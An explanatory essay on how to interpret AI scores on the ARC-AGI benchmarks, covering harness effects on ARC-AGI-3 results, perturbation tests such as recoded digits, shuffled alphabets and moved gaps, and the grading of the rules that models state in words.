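Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. This was the last competition to use ARC-AGI-2, and the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The new benchmark will have tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

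Scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure how few actions a solver needs on each level compared with a human baseline, rather than the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A solver scores 100% by finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. This standard is demanding because it leaves out people who gave up or got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

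### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setting and 99.9% in another when the Foundation tested it on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model and controls what the model keeps from earlier turns.

The standard harness is the same for every developer's model. The model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward, but loses the rest of its reasoning between turns. The alternative, which the Foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own settings. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than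 it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, its model from July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

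GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was therefore partly a memory problem. The model had the same weights in both tests, so better training or extra practice cannot explain the rise. Anyone who took the 13.3% score as a measure of the model's ability to infer hidden rules would have badly underestimated that ability.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a harness can do some of the solving. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one that has the model write each game's mechanics as a program and test the program against what has happened so far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. The team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the figure a little. More importantly, people who know what ARC-AGI-3 games are like decided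 how the model should approach the games, so they deserve some of the credit for the score.

Chollet applies a similar standard. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer and rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Astra's 99.9% is legitimate by this standard. The Foundation now reports results from both the standard harness, to compare developers like for like, and the adapter, to show what a model can do with the tools designed for it.

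The higher score is the better guide to whether Astra can work out a game's rules. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which would be hard by trial and error. Its notes also contained compact descriptions of the game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and the rules for how objects affected one another. Astra may still have practised on similar games. ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. Developers can also imitate its 25 public games.

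Comparisons over time should use the same harness for both models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin notes that the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement for two months. By December, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%.

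### Reading a drop and a recovery

In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches to the ARC benchmarks and concluded that accuracy falls by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system. They reported that people stay close to perfect on every version, and so took the drop as a sign that the systems are fundamentally limited in combining rules.

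Both halves of this argument are weaker than they look. The strongest model in the survey's abstract, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 93.0% on the first benchmark and 68.8% on the second, a fall of about a quarter. The near-perfect human figure is for panels, where a puzzle counts as solved if some of the people who tried it succeeded. The survey itself reports that the average individual scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten months later, the best commercial models score only about three points lower on the second benchmark than on the first, so the limitation was not fundamental to this kind of system.

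The recovery is harder to interpret than the drop. Memorised answers alone can't explain it, because Chen's system ran offline on puzzles that the Foundation had never sent to a developer's server and still solved more than nine in ten. The two main remaining explanations are that the systems became better at inferring rules, and that their developers learned what ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are like and trained them on large numbers of imitations. Both probably happened. The speed of the recovery doesn't help distinguish them, because a few months is enough time for either.

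A better test is to score models on a new format the day it appears, before anyone has practised it. Models that had done well on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The drop fits the practice explanation, but it can't be attributed to unfamiliar rules, because ARC-AGI-3 also demands exploration, planning and a long memory, and the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the official harness could greatly limit a model's score.

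ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, even though the format is the same. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need one or two steps of reasoning, while many in ARC-AGI-2 need several, each depending on the one before. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 90% of two-step puzzles but only about 66% of eight-step ones, even if it has memorised nothing.

The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from a solver that has nothing to remember. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, starts with a new, untrained network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. That is a fivefold drop, steeper than the one in the survey, and practice on other puzzles cannot have caused it. (Its designers may have had ARC-AGI-1 in mind when they chose the network's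 structure, which could account for some of the gap.)

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Few of them are likely to have practised either set, so the 12-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much harder the second set is. If a model's score fell by 12 points between the same two sets, the difference in difficulty could explain the fall without any memorisation of the training puzzles, but a 40-point fall would be suspicious.

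An experimenter who writes new puzzles should give both the old and the new ones to people who have seen neither, and match the two sets by how many of those people solve them. If the model still does much worse on the new set, practice becomes a more likely explanation than difficulty. The match will not be perfect, because some things, such as large grids, are hard for models but easy for people.

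Where no human data exist, comparing models can help. In ARC Prize's table, three models scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 60.4%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 72.9%, and a later version of V4.1 Flash 78.1%. The puzzles were equally hard for all three, so difficulty alone can't explain why Kimi K3's score fell by 34 points and the later V4.1 Flash's by 16. Kimi K3's first score may have depended more on practice, or the model may simply be worse at long chains of steps. Short new puzzles, no harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, would help to separate these explanations, because Kimi K3 should fall behind on them too if practice was the reason.

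## Changing how the puzzle is shown while keeping the rule

New puzzles take a long time to write and are hard to match to old ones for difficulty. An experimenter can avoid both problems by keeping the old puzzles and changing only how they look. In a perturbation test, the model attempts the same puzzles twice, once in their usual form and once after a change that leaves the rule the same. For example, "keep the largest object" applies whether the objects are red or green, and whether the grid is written in digits or letters. A model that induced the rule should do about as well both times, while one that relied on familiar digits or layouts, or on remembered answers, should do worse on the changed version.

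Almost any change to a puzzle also changes something else. Letters may be harder for a model to read than digits, and a wider grid takes more text to write out. Most of the work in a perturbation test is therefore finding out why accuracy fell.

### Replacing digits with symbols

Beger and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had noticed that models often stated rules about the digits that stand for the colours, so they replaced every digit with a symbol. The row 0 2 2 0 5 0, for example, would become ! & & ! % !. They kept the usual prompt, set the reasoning effort to medium, and ran the two public evaluation sets twice in each encoding.

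| Public evaluation set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% | 8 points |

Two runs in the same encoding never differ by more than four points, so the drop on ARC-AGI-1 is probably not due to chance. The result for ARC-AGI-2 is less certain, because eight points on 120 puzzles is only nine or ten puzzles.

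Beger's team suggests that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits that usually encode ARC puzzles, so its skill depends on that encoding. The model may also be using numerical shortcuts, such as sorting shapes by colour number. If so, the standard scores overstate how well it would do on puzzles in a form it was not trained on.

But GPT-5.2 still solved 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, 82% as many as it solved with digits. A model that mainly recited stored answers or compared colour numbers would have lost far more accuracy. GPT-5.2 may still have used unintended rules, though, because recoding only removes shortcuts that depend on the digits. In the earlier puzzle with two objects in a row, "delete the object with the highest colour number" stops making sense once the colours are & and %, but "keep the leftmost object" and "delete single cells" still fit the demonstrations.

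Accuracy might instead drop because symbols are harder to work with. Models have read far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation marks. They may merge neighbouring marks into a single token, which would make it harder to tell where one cell ends and the next begins. Marks such as & and % also have special meanings in computer code. A model could therefore work out the right rule but make more mistakes applying it.

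This explanation also fits the larger proportional loss on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.2 kept about two-thirds of its score. That benchmark involves longer chains of reasoning, so extra errors at each step add up.

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani and colleagues (2023) gave language models patterns to complete, including ARC grids, and wrote some of the patterns in tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The models did worse with the random tokens but kept part of their ability. Developers had probably not yet trained those models heavily on ARC-style puzzles, so the result gives some support to the idea that unfamiliar tokens can cause a partial loss without overfitting to ARC.

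### Permuting the digits

A better control would keep the digits but swap them around. If every 5 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 5, the text looks as familiar as before, but the grid no longer matches anything the model may have memorised. There are 362,880 ways to rearrange the digits 1 to 9. Models may have learned to treat 0 as the empty background, so it makes sense to leave it alone at first and move it in a separate test.

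Swapping digits also changes which unintended rules fit. These are the two demonstrations from the earlier puzzle, before and after exchanging 5 and 1:

| | Original | 5 and 1 exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 0 2 2 0 5 0 → 0 2 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 1 0 → 0 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Demonstration 2 | 3 3 3 0 8 0 → 3 3 3 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 0 8 0 → 3 3 3 0 0 0 |

In the original, the deleted object always has the higher number. After the exchange, it has the lower number in one demonstration and the higher number in the other, so neither "delete the highest" nor "delete the lowest" fits both, but "keep the largest object" still does. Fewer rules fit the altered puzzle than the original, so a model that induces rules should do at least as well on it.

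The possible explanations for GPT-5.2's drop now predict different results:

| Cause of the drop | Accuracy with permuted digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols are hard to read | About the same as with the usual digits | Lower |
| The model remembers answers, or has habits tied to particular digits | Lower | Lower |
| The model uses numerical shortcuts | Lower on puzzles where the shortcut happened to work, higher where it misled | The same, unless the symbols cause trouble of their own |

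To separate remembered answers from habits, the experimenter could repeat the comparison on unpublished puzzles. Any drop in performance with permuted digits would then have to come from something other than memory.

Permuted digits are also an imperfect control, because developers often train on recoloured copies of puzzles. A model may have been trained on exactly this change, and steady accuracy would then be weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar forms. So it is worth testing symbols as well, and checking that the model can read them. The experimenter might ask it to copy out a symbol grid, or give it a key that turns the symbols into permuted digits. If accuracy recovers with the key, the model probably had trouble reading the symbols.

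### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Psychologists and computer scientists have already argued at length about a similar drop on letter-string analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m.

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave such problems to 57 students and to OpenAI's GPT-3. The problems used six kinds of change, such as moving the last letter forward, deleting a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. In harder versions, the new string also differed in form, for example by running backwards or having every letter doubled. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times as high. On a problem that half the students solved, GPT-3 would have about a 64% chance of answering correctly. Webb's team concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability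 to reason by analogy, but noted that its accuracy fell when they changed the format or left out the opening line of the prompt.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them there. They put the alphabet in random order, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and printed it in every prompt. They also increased the step from one letter to two. In this alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k, so t n j r should become t n j a.

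GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem, while the accuracy of 121 students stayed high. On the other two kinds, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, GPT-3 did about as well as it had with the normal alphabet. Hodel and West point out that a solver can answer these two by deleting or rearranging letters already in the string. The other four require picking a new letter from the unfamiliar alphabet.

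Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the normal alphabet, with seven alphabets and 420 problems at each level. They also made two alphabets out of symbols. Human accuracy hardly changed as the alphabets became stranger. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell with the rearranged letters and fell sharply again with the symbols.

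A larger follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), confirmed this on simple problems. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. The gap shrank on harder problems, mainly because people also struggled with them. When the new string also differed in form, people solved 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

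Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could use the altered alphabets by asking which letter came just after or just before a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time at every level, and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 had more trouble with the previous letter, getting only 49% right on the affected letters when two had moved. At least for GPT-4, a failure to understand the alphabet seemed unlikely to explain its errors on the puzzles.

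They also sorted the wrong answers. Given a b c d → a b c e, a solver who turns i j k l into i j k e has followed a rule that fits the example, "replace the last letter with e". Answers like this made up 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The two models more often applied a rule that contradicted the example, or gave an answer with no discernible rule. This is better evidence than its low score that GPT-3 was not inducing rules, because an unfamiliar alphabet should not stop a solver from finding a rule as simple as "replace the last letter with e".

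### Was it the counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. A model has learned from many examples that e follows d in the normal alphabet. With a shuffled one, it has to find each letter's position in a list and work out how far apart two positions are, and language models were known to be bad at counting.

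Webb's team tested this by comparing GPT-4 with a version that could write and run its own programs. On the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right. Letting it reason in writing first helped somewhat but left it well below people. The version with code did about as well as people. Nobody told it to use code, and it used the code only to look up the letters' positions. When the team told this version not to run any code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than some other feature of the system.

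GPT-4 could be poor at counting and still get a near-perfect score on Lewis and Mitchell's check, because a model can name the letter after k by finding k in the list and reading the next entry. Seeing that b is two places after k requires measuring a distance. When Webb's team asked GPT-4 for distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range. So the check tested the wrong skill, at least for Hodel and West's two-letter steps. The counting explanation is weaker for Lewis and Mitchell's simple problems, where the step was one letter and most of the alphabet was sometimes still in its normal order.

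In a 2024 preprint of the reply, Webb and colleagues report that the version with code solved 70 of 120 problems. Nine of its 50 errors came from one type of problem, in which it had to extend a string by a letter two places on. In those nine, it did not use code to measure the step and wrongly assumed a step of one. It did measure the step in the one problem of this type that it solved. This difference is good evidence for the counting explanation.

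Many of the remaining errors were unrelated to counting and followed an alternative rule that also fits the example. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and gives h a q r j. Of the 50 errors, 23 were of this kind. In the published version the share is 38%, about the same as for people. So once GPT-4 could count, it made fewer errors, and they looked more like human ones.

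One objection is that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. After the lookup, q a h v → q a h m becomes 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17, and number sequences are common in training data. Webb's team accepts this, but replies that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms. This is fair, because GPT-4 chose the translation and wrote the code itself. Still, the experiment shows only that GPT-4 could find the rule in a sequence of numbers. We don't yet know whether it could find the same rule in an unfamiliar ordering without translating it first.

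The problems had been online before GPT-4's training data ended, so Webb's team also tested a second shuffled alphabet and got nearly identical results. An older version of GPT-4, trained before Hodel and West published, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

Later work mostly repeats the original finding without the code. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared children, adults and language models on the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults easily applied their skill to the unfamiliar sequences, but the models did not. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell as the alphabet differed more from the normal one.

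The direction of a letter change can affect accuracy even with the normal alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models largely mastered moving the last letter forward in the alphabet after two examples, but had more trouble moving the first letter back. One, a version of Google's Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time but the unchanged last letter right every time, so it was evidently leaving the correct letters alone. People also find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards, so this looks like a difficulty with the alphabetical sequence rather than with the idea of the puzzle.

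Published tests of altered alphabets seem to include no models released after 2024. Current reasoning models can work through a list position by position before they answer, so the old failure rates probably don't predict their performance well.

### Changes that should be harmless

Webb's team modelled a set of number puzzles on Raven's matrices. Each puzzle is a 3×3 table of digits with the last entry missing. In their follow-up, Lewis and Mitchell altered the puzzles in two ways, by replacing the digits with symbols and by moving the gap to a random place in the table.

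| | Original | Symbols | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Here symbols made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that unfamiliar symbols always trouble a language model. But the symbol set was probably easier than the original one, which could hide part of a real drop in performance. Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out puzzles in which the digits rise or fall, since symbols have no order, and Webb's team had found that such puzzles are harder than the rest. The tables are also much smaller than ARC grids, where a model may have to keep track of hundreds of symbols.

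Both models scored more than 30 points lower when the gap was moved. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple table, so it understood the format. A likely reason for the drop is that a language model writes text from left to right. It can fill a gap at the end by continuing the sequence, but to fill one in the middle it has to use entries that come afterwards. If GPT-4 had worked out the rule governing the rows and columns, the position of the gap should have mattered much less. The drop is the strongest sign of pattern matching in the exchange, because moving the gap adds no symbols, text or counting, and people did slightly better with it moved.

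Changes of this sort are especially useful because they are very unlikely to make a puzzle harder. Lewis and Mitchell found another example in Webb's data, where GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. It was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 11 of 18 when it came second. Eighteen problems are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but an experimenter can easily make similar changes to grid puzzles by reordering the demonstrations or mirroring every grid. Mirroring changes rules that mention a direction, so "move everything left" becomes "move everything right", but the new rule is no harder to state.

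### The same rule on a larger grid

Changing grid size is riskier because larger grids are harder whatever the rule. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) handled this problem well in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*. They used generators from ARC-TGI to make small (at most 15×15) and large (bigger than 16×16) versions of puzzles with the same underlying rules. They trained one copy of each model on small grids and another on large grids, then tested both copies on both sizes.

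The results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, were:

| | Tested on small grids | Tested on large grids |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on small grids | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Trained on large grids | 51.4% | 65.0% |

The model reached 65% on large grids after training on them (bottom row), so its result on large grids in the top row doesn't mean they are too hard for a model this small. Averaged over the table, scores were about 15 points lower on large grids than on small ones, and about 29 points lower on a size the model had not trained on than on one it had. Training on the tested size therefore mattered roughly twice as much as the size itself.

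The other two models Nishat's team tested also failed badly when they moved from small grids to large ones. T5Gemma, a Google model with about two billion parameters, fell from 64.4% to 5.9%. But after training on large grids, it did better on small grids (45.0%) than on large ones (33.9%), so it probably had more trouble with long inputs than Qwen, which can take in about four times as much text.

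These are good reasons to think that the small models had learned something narrower than the rules. But a model trained only on small grids has not been trained to keep track of rows and columns in long text, so it might have learned the rule but lose track of where the cells are. An experimenter could test this by training a model on small grids for one set of rules and on large grids for a different set, then testing the first set on large grids. If accuracy recovered, the missing skill was reading large grids. If it stayed low, the model had probably tied each rule to the grid size it was trained on.

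Nishat and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on the same puzzles. Going from one demonstration to four raised Qwen's accuracy from 36.7% to 51.9%, as one would expect if extra demonstrations help to narrow down the rule, but T5Gemma's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 23.4%. More demonstrations cannot make a rule harder to identify, so the most plausible reason for the drop is again the longer input.

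The study's models are tiny by current standards, and Nishat's team did not repeat the training runs with different random starts to see how much the results vary. The team also trained the models on the same families of rules that it tested. The experiment therefore tests whether a practised rule carries over to a new size, and provides little evidence about whether a large model can infer an unfamiliar rule from three demonstrations.

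### From text to images

Models' scores drop steeply when ARC puzzles are shown as pictures, which seems a fair way to test them because people usually see the puzzles that way too. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues found that models given pictures often misjudged even the size of the grid, and that OpenAI's o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles unaided and 29.2% when it could analyse the pictures with code.

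Even a low rate of misreading can cause serious problems. A puzzle with three demonstrations and a test input, all on 10×10 grids, contains 700 cells. A model that reads each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would read all 700 correctly in fewer than one puzzle in a thousand. At 99.9%, it would do so in about half of puzzles. A solver can often find the rule despite a few misread cells in the demonstrations, but a single misread cell in the test input can make the answer wrong.

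In *EasyARC*, Unsal and Akkus (2025) built a set of simpler puzzles after finding that models scored close to zero on ARC when given only images. The grids are mostly between 3 and 10 cells on a side, and a generator produces puzzles of five types at three levels of difficulty. In one type, the solver has to draw a line or a cross through a marked cell. In another, it has to count cells of the less common colour. Four of the five models scored below 20%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Each model had one attempt, and all five are now old.

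Unsal and Akkus then read the models' answers. Some models correctly wrote that a diagonal should pass through the marked cell but drew it in the wrong place. Others drew only the half of the diagonal above the cell. These models had the rule, or most of it, but failed to locate or draw things accurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on puzzles that depend on broad features, such as which side of the grid sets the colour, and worst on counting. Unsal and Akkus compare this to seeing a blurry picture.

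But in some errors, the models got the rule wrong. In the harder counting puzzles, the solver has to find the largest connected group of cells and count its cells. Models usually worked out that the answer should be in the less common colour, but never worked out that they had to count the largest group. They might have failed to detect the groups, or detected them without using them to infer the rule. Testing the models on text versions of the same puzzles would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

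Similar doubts apply to other visual puzzles, such as Bongard problems, in which the solver must say what distinguishes two sets of drawings. Beger and colleagues cite several studies in which models did poorly on these problems, apparently more because of failures in perception than in reasoning.

An experimenter can separate errors in reading the image from errors in applying the rule by having the model copy each image into digits before it solves the puzzle. Suppose the rule is "keep the largest object" and the test input is 0 7 0 4 4 4. If the model copies it as 0 7 0 4 4 0 and answers 0 0 0 4 4 0, it has misread the image, because its answer is correct for the row it copied. If the model copies the row correctly and answers 0 7 0 0 0 0, it has probably followed a different rule, such as keeping the leftmost object.

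Copying does change the task, because afterwards the model can work from the text and ignore the picture. Some models do this anyway. Unsal and Akkus noticed that QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, first turned the images into text and then reasoned about that. Working from text is mostly an advantage in a study of rule induction, but it defeats the purpose of a study of visual reasoning.

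### Describing objects instead of cells

Text also creates perception problems, because it separates cells that touch vertically. Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, found that this separation made a large difference to GPT-4. The model solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles from the usual text, but did better on puzzles the team designed to fit on a single row, where every object stays in one piece.

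Xu's team then used a separate program to pick out the objects in each grid and describe them to GPT-4. A description of 0 7 0 4 4 4 might list one cell of colour 7 in the second position and a block of three cells of colour 4 starting in the fourth. With these descriptions, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many of the ARC puzzles and almost all of the single-row ones. The model and the rules were the same, so many of its earlier failures must have come from trouble finding the objects in the text.

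However, the description also gives the model part of the solution. Whoever wrote the program decided that touching cells of one colour form an object, and chose to report size and position. In "keep the largest object", most of the difficulty is noticing that there are objects and that they differ in size. The description also makes the model less likely to use some unintended rules, because it no longer presents the grid as a string of digits with fixed positions.

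Researchers can limit this help by using one program for every puzzle, writing it before anyone looks at the rules, and having it list many properties instead of only the useful ones. Including puzzles where objects don't matter, such as ones about alternating rows, would also show whether the program helps in general or only when its definition of an object matches the puzzle author's.

### How to run a perturbation test

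The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

1. Change one thing at a time. Hodel and West changed the alphabet and the step size together, which made the counting problem worse and the result harder to interpret. Write down in advance which unintended rules the change should break, and have people solve the altered puzzles to make sure the rule still comes through.

2. Test the skills the change demands, using the exact operation the puzzle needs. If a solver has to measure distances in a new alphabet, ask for distances. For a new encoding, ask the model to copy a grid, give its height and width, and name the colour of a particular cell.

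3. Add a version that is just as different from the original but adds no difficulty, such as permuted digits alongside symbols, or reordered demonstrations.

4. Run every version several times and compare the results puzzle by puzzle. Suppose a model solves 316 of 400 puzzles with digits and 260 with symbols. It might have lost 60 puzzles and gained 4, in which case those 60 deserve a close look for shortcuts. Or it might have lost 110 and gained 54, which suggests that many of its answers were unstable to begin with. Repeated runs in the same encoding show how much of this turnover to expect by chance. If the change made no difference, losses and gains should be about equal, and (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) should rarely exceed 2. In these two cases it is 7.0 and 4.4.

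5. Compare the wrong answers with those that specific unintended rules would give. A model that keeps answering as if it were sorting by colour number has revealed much more than one whose accuracy merely fell.

6. Remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Let the model count with code, or give it a correct transcription of the image. If accuracy returns to its original level, the obstacle was the cause, and the drop is no evidence that the model lacked the rule.

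## Asking the model to state its rule in words

Changing how a puzzle looks can reveal that a model depends on something irrelevant, such as the digits or the position of a gap, but it seldom reveals which rule the model followed instead. A more direct approach is to have the model write down its rule along with its answer. A grader can then compare that rule with the one the puzzle's author intended, whether or not the answer grid is right.

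### Grading the rule and the grid separately

Beger and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each in a fresh session, and asked for a rule in plain English together with the output grid. The models received the puzzles either as rows of digits or as pictures, with and without permission to run Python code. For comparison, the team used people's first guesses from Moskvichev's 2023 study, in which participants saw the puzzles as pictures. Those participants also wrote down their rules, but the experimenters collected them only for correct grids.

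These are the shares of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, from the October 2026 version of the study:

| | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The team then labelled each rule "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" or "incorrect". One member chose a label, a second checked it, and the group discussed any disagreement. They graded o3's rules in every setting, but Claude's and Gemini's only in the settings with Python.

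Four people separately labelled the same 192 rules to test how much the labels depended on the grader. On average, two graders agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for this kind of judgment, but two graders still disagreed on about one rule in seven, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

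### Four rules for one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each input contains several objects, and the solver has to remove the top one and the bottom one. A person and the three models, working from text, gave these rules (shortened here):

| Solver | Stated rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep those in between | Correct-intended |
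| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fits the demonstrations because the top and bottom objects happen to come first when the shapes are sorted this way, but it led to a wrong answer on the test input. o3's rule does not even fit all the demonstrations, which o3 could have checked.

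An unintended rule can also produce a correct grid. The earlier example of picking the middle cell of a row is based on a real puzzle. For that puzzle, o3's stated rule was to return the middle element. Claude's was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Claude's rule is similar to the made-up "median digit" rule, and it gave the right cell.

Other unintended rules did not involve the digits. In one puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works on the demonstrations because a partly covered shape has cells missing, and Beger's team notes that it would also work on the puzzle's other test inputs. It would fail if the bottom shape were a solid block and a shape above it were full of holes.

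### Right answers without the intended rule

This table shows the rules that came with correct grids. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
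| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the test inputs, but it also stated the intended rule for only about 55% (0.756 × 0.727). Its score would therefore overstate how often it grasped the intended idea by about 20 points.

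Including the wrong grids changes the ranking of the models. Claude stated the intended rule for 30% of the grids it got wrong, while o3 did so for 9%. Across correct and wrong grids together, Claude and o3 each stated the intended rule for about 57% of test inputs, and Gemini did so for 46%. o3's lead of more than 20 points over Claude in accuracy therefore arose because Claude often failed to carry out a good rule and o3 often produced the correct grid with a different one.

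Over half of o3's wrong grids (52%) came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration. Beger's percentages also imply that o3's grid was correct for 96% of intended rules, 55% of unintended ones and 35% of incorrect ones. Harder puzzles probably account for part of this gap, since they make both the rule and the grid more likely to be wrong. But the gap does suggest that an unintended rule makes a correct grid less likely, even on a benchmark where such rules often work.

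An unintended rule is still a rule, and o3 does much better when such rules are counted. For about 86% of test inputs, it stated a rule that fitted all the demonstrations. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a few of these "rules" were lists of separate cases, which are closer to a record of the demonstrations than to a rule. In a puzzle about completing a shape, for example, o3 tied each output shape to the number of coloured cells in that particular demonstration.

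A model's rule for a puzzle can also change between attempts. Beger's team ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, from text and without Python. The overall percentages were steady, but only about 55% of the test inputs got the same rule label all three times. Pairs of runs agreed on the label 66% to 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement, though probably not most of it, could come from the grading, since two people labelling the same rule agreed only 85% of the time.

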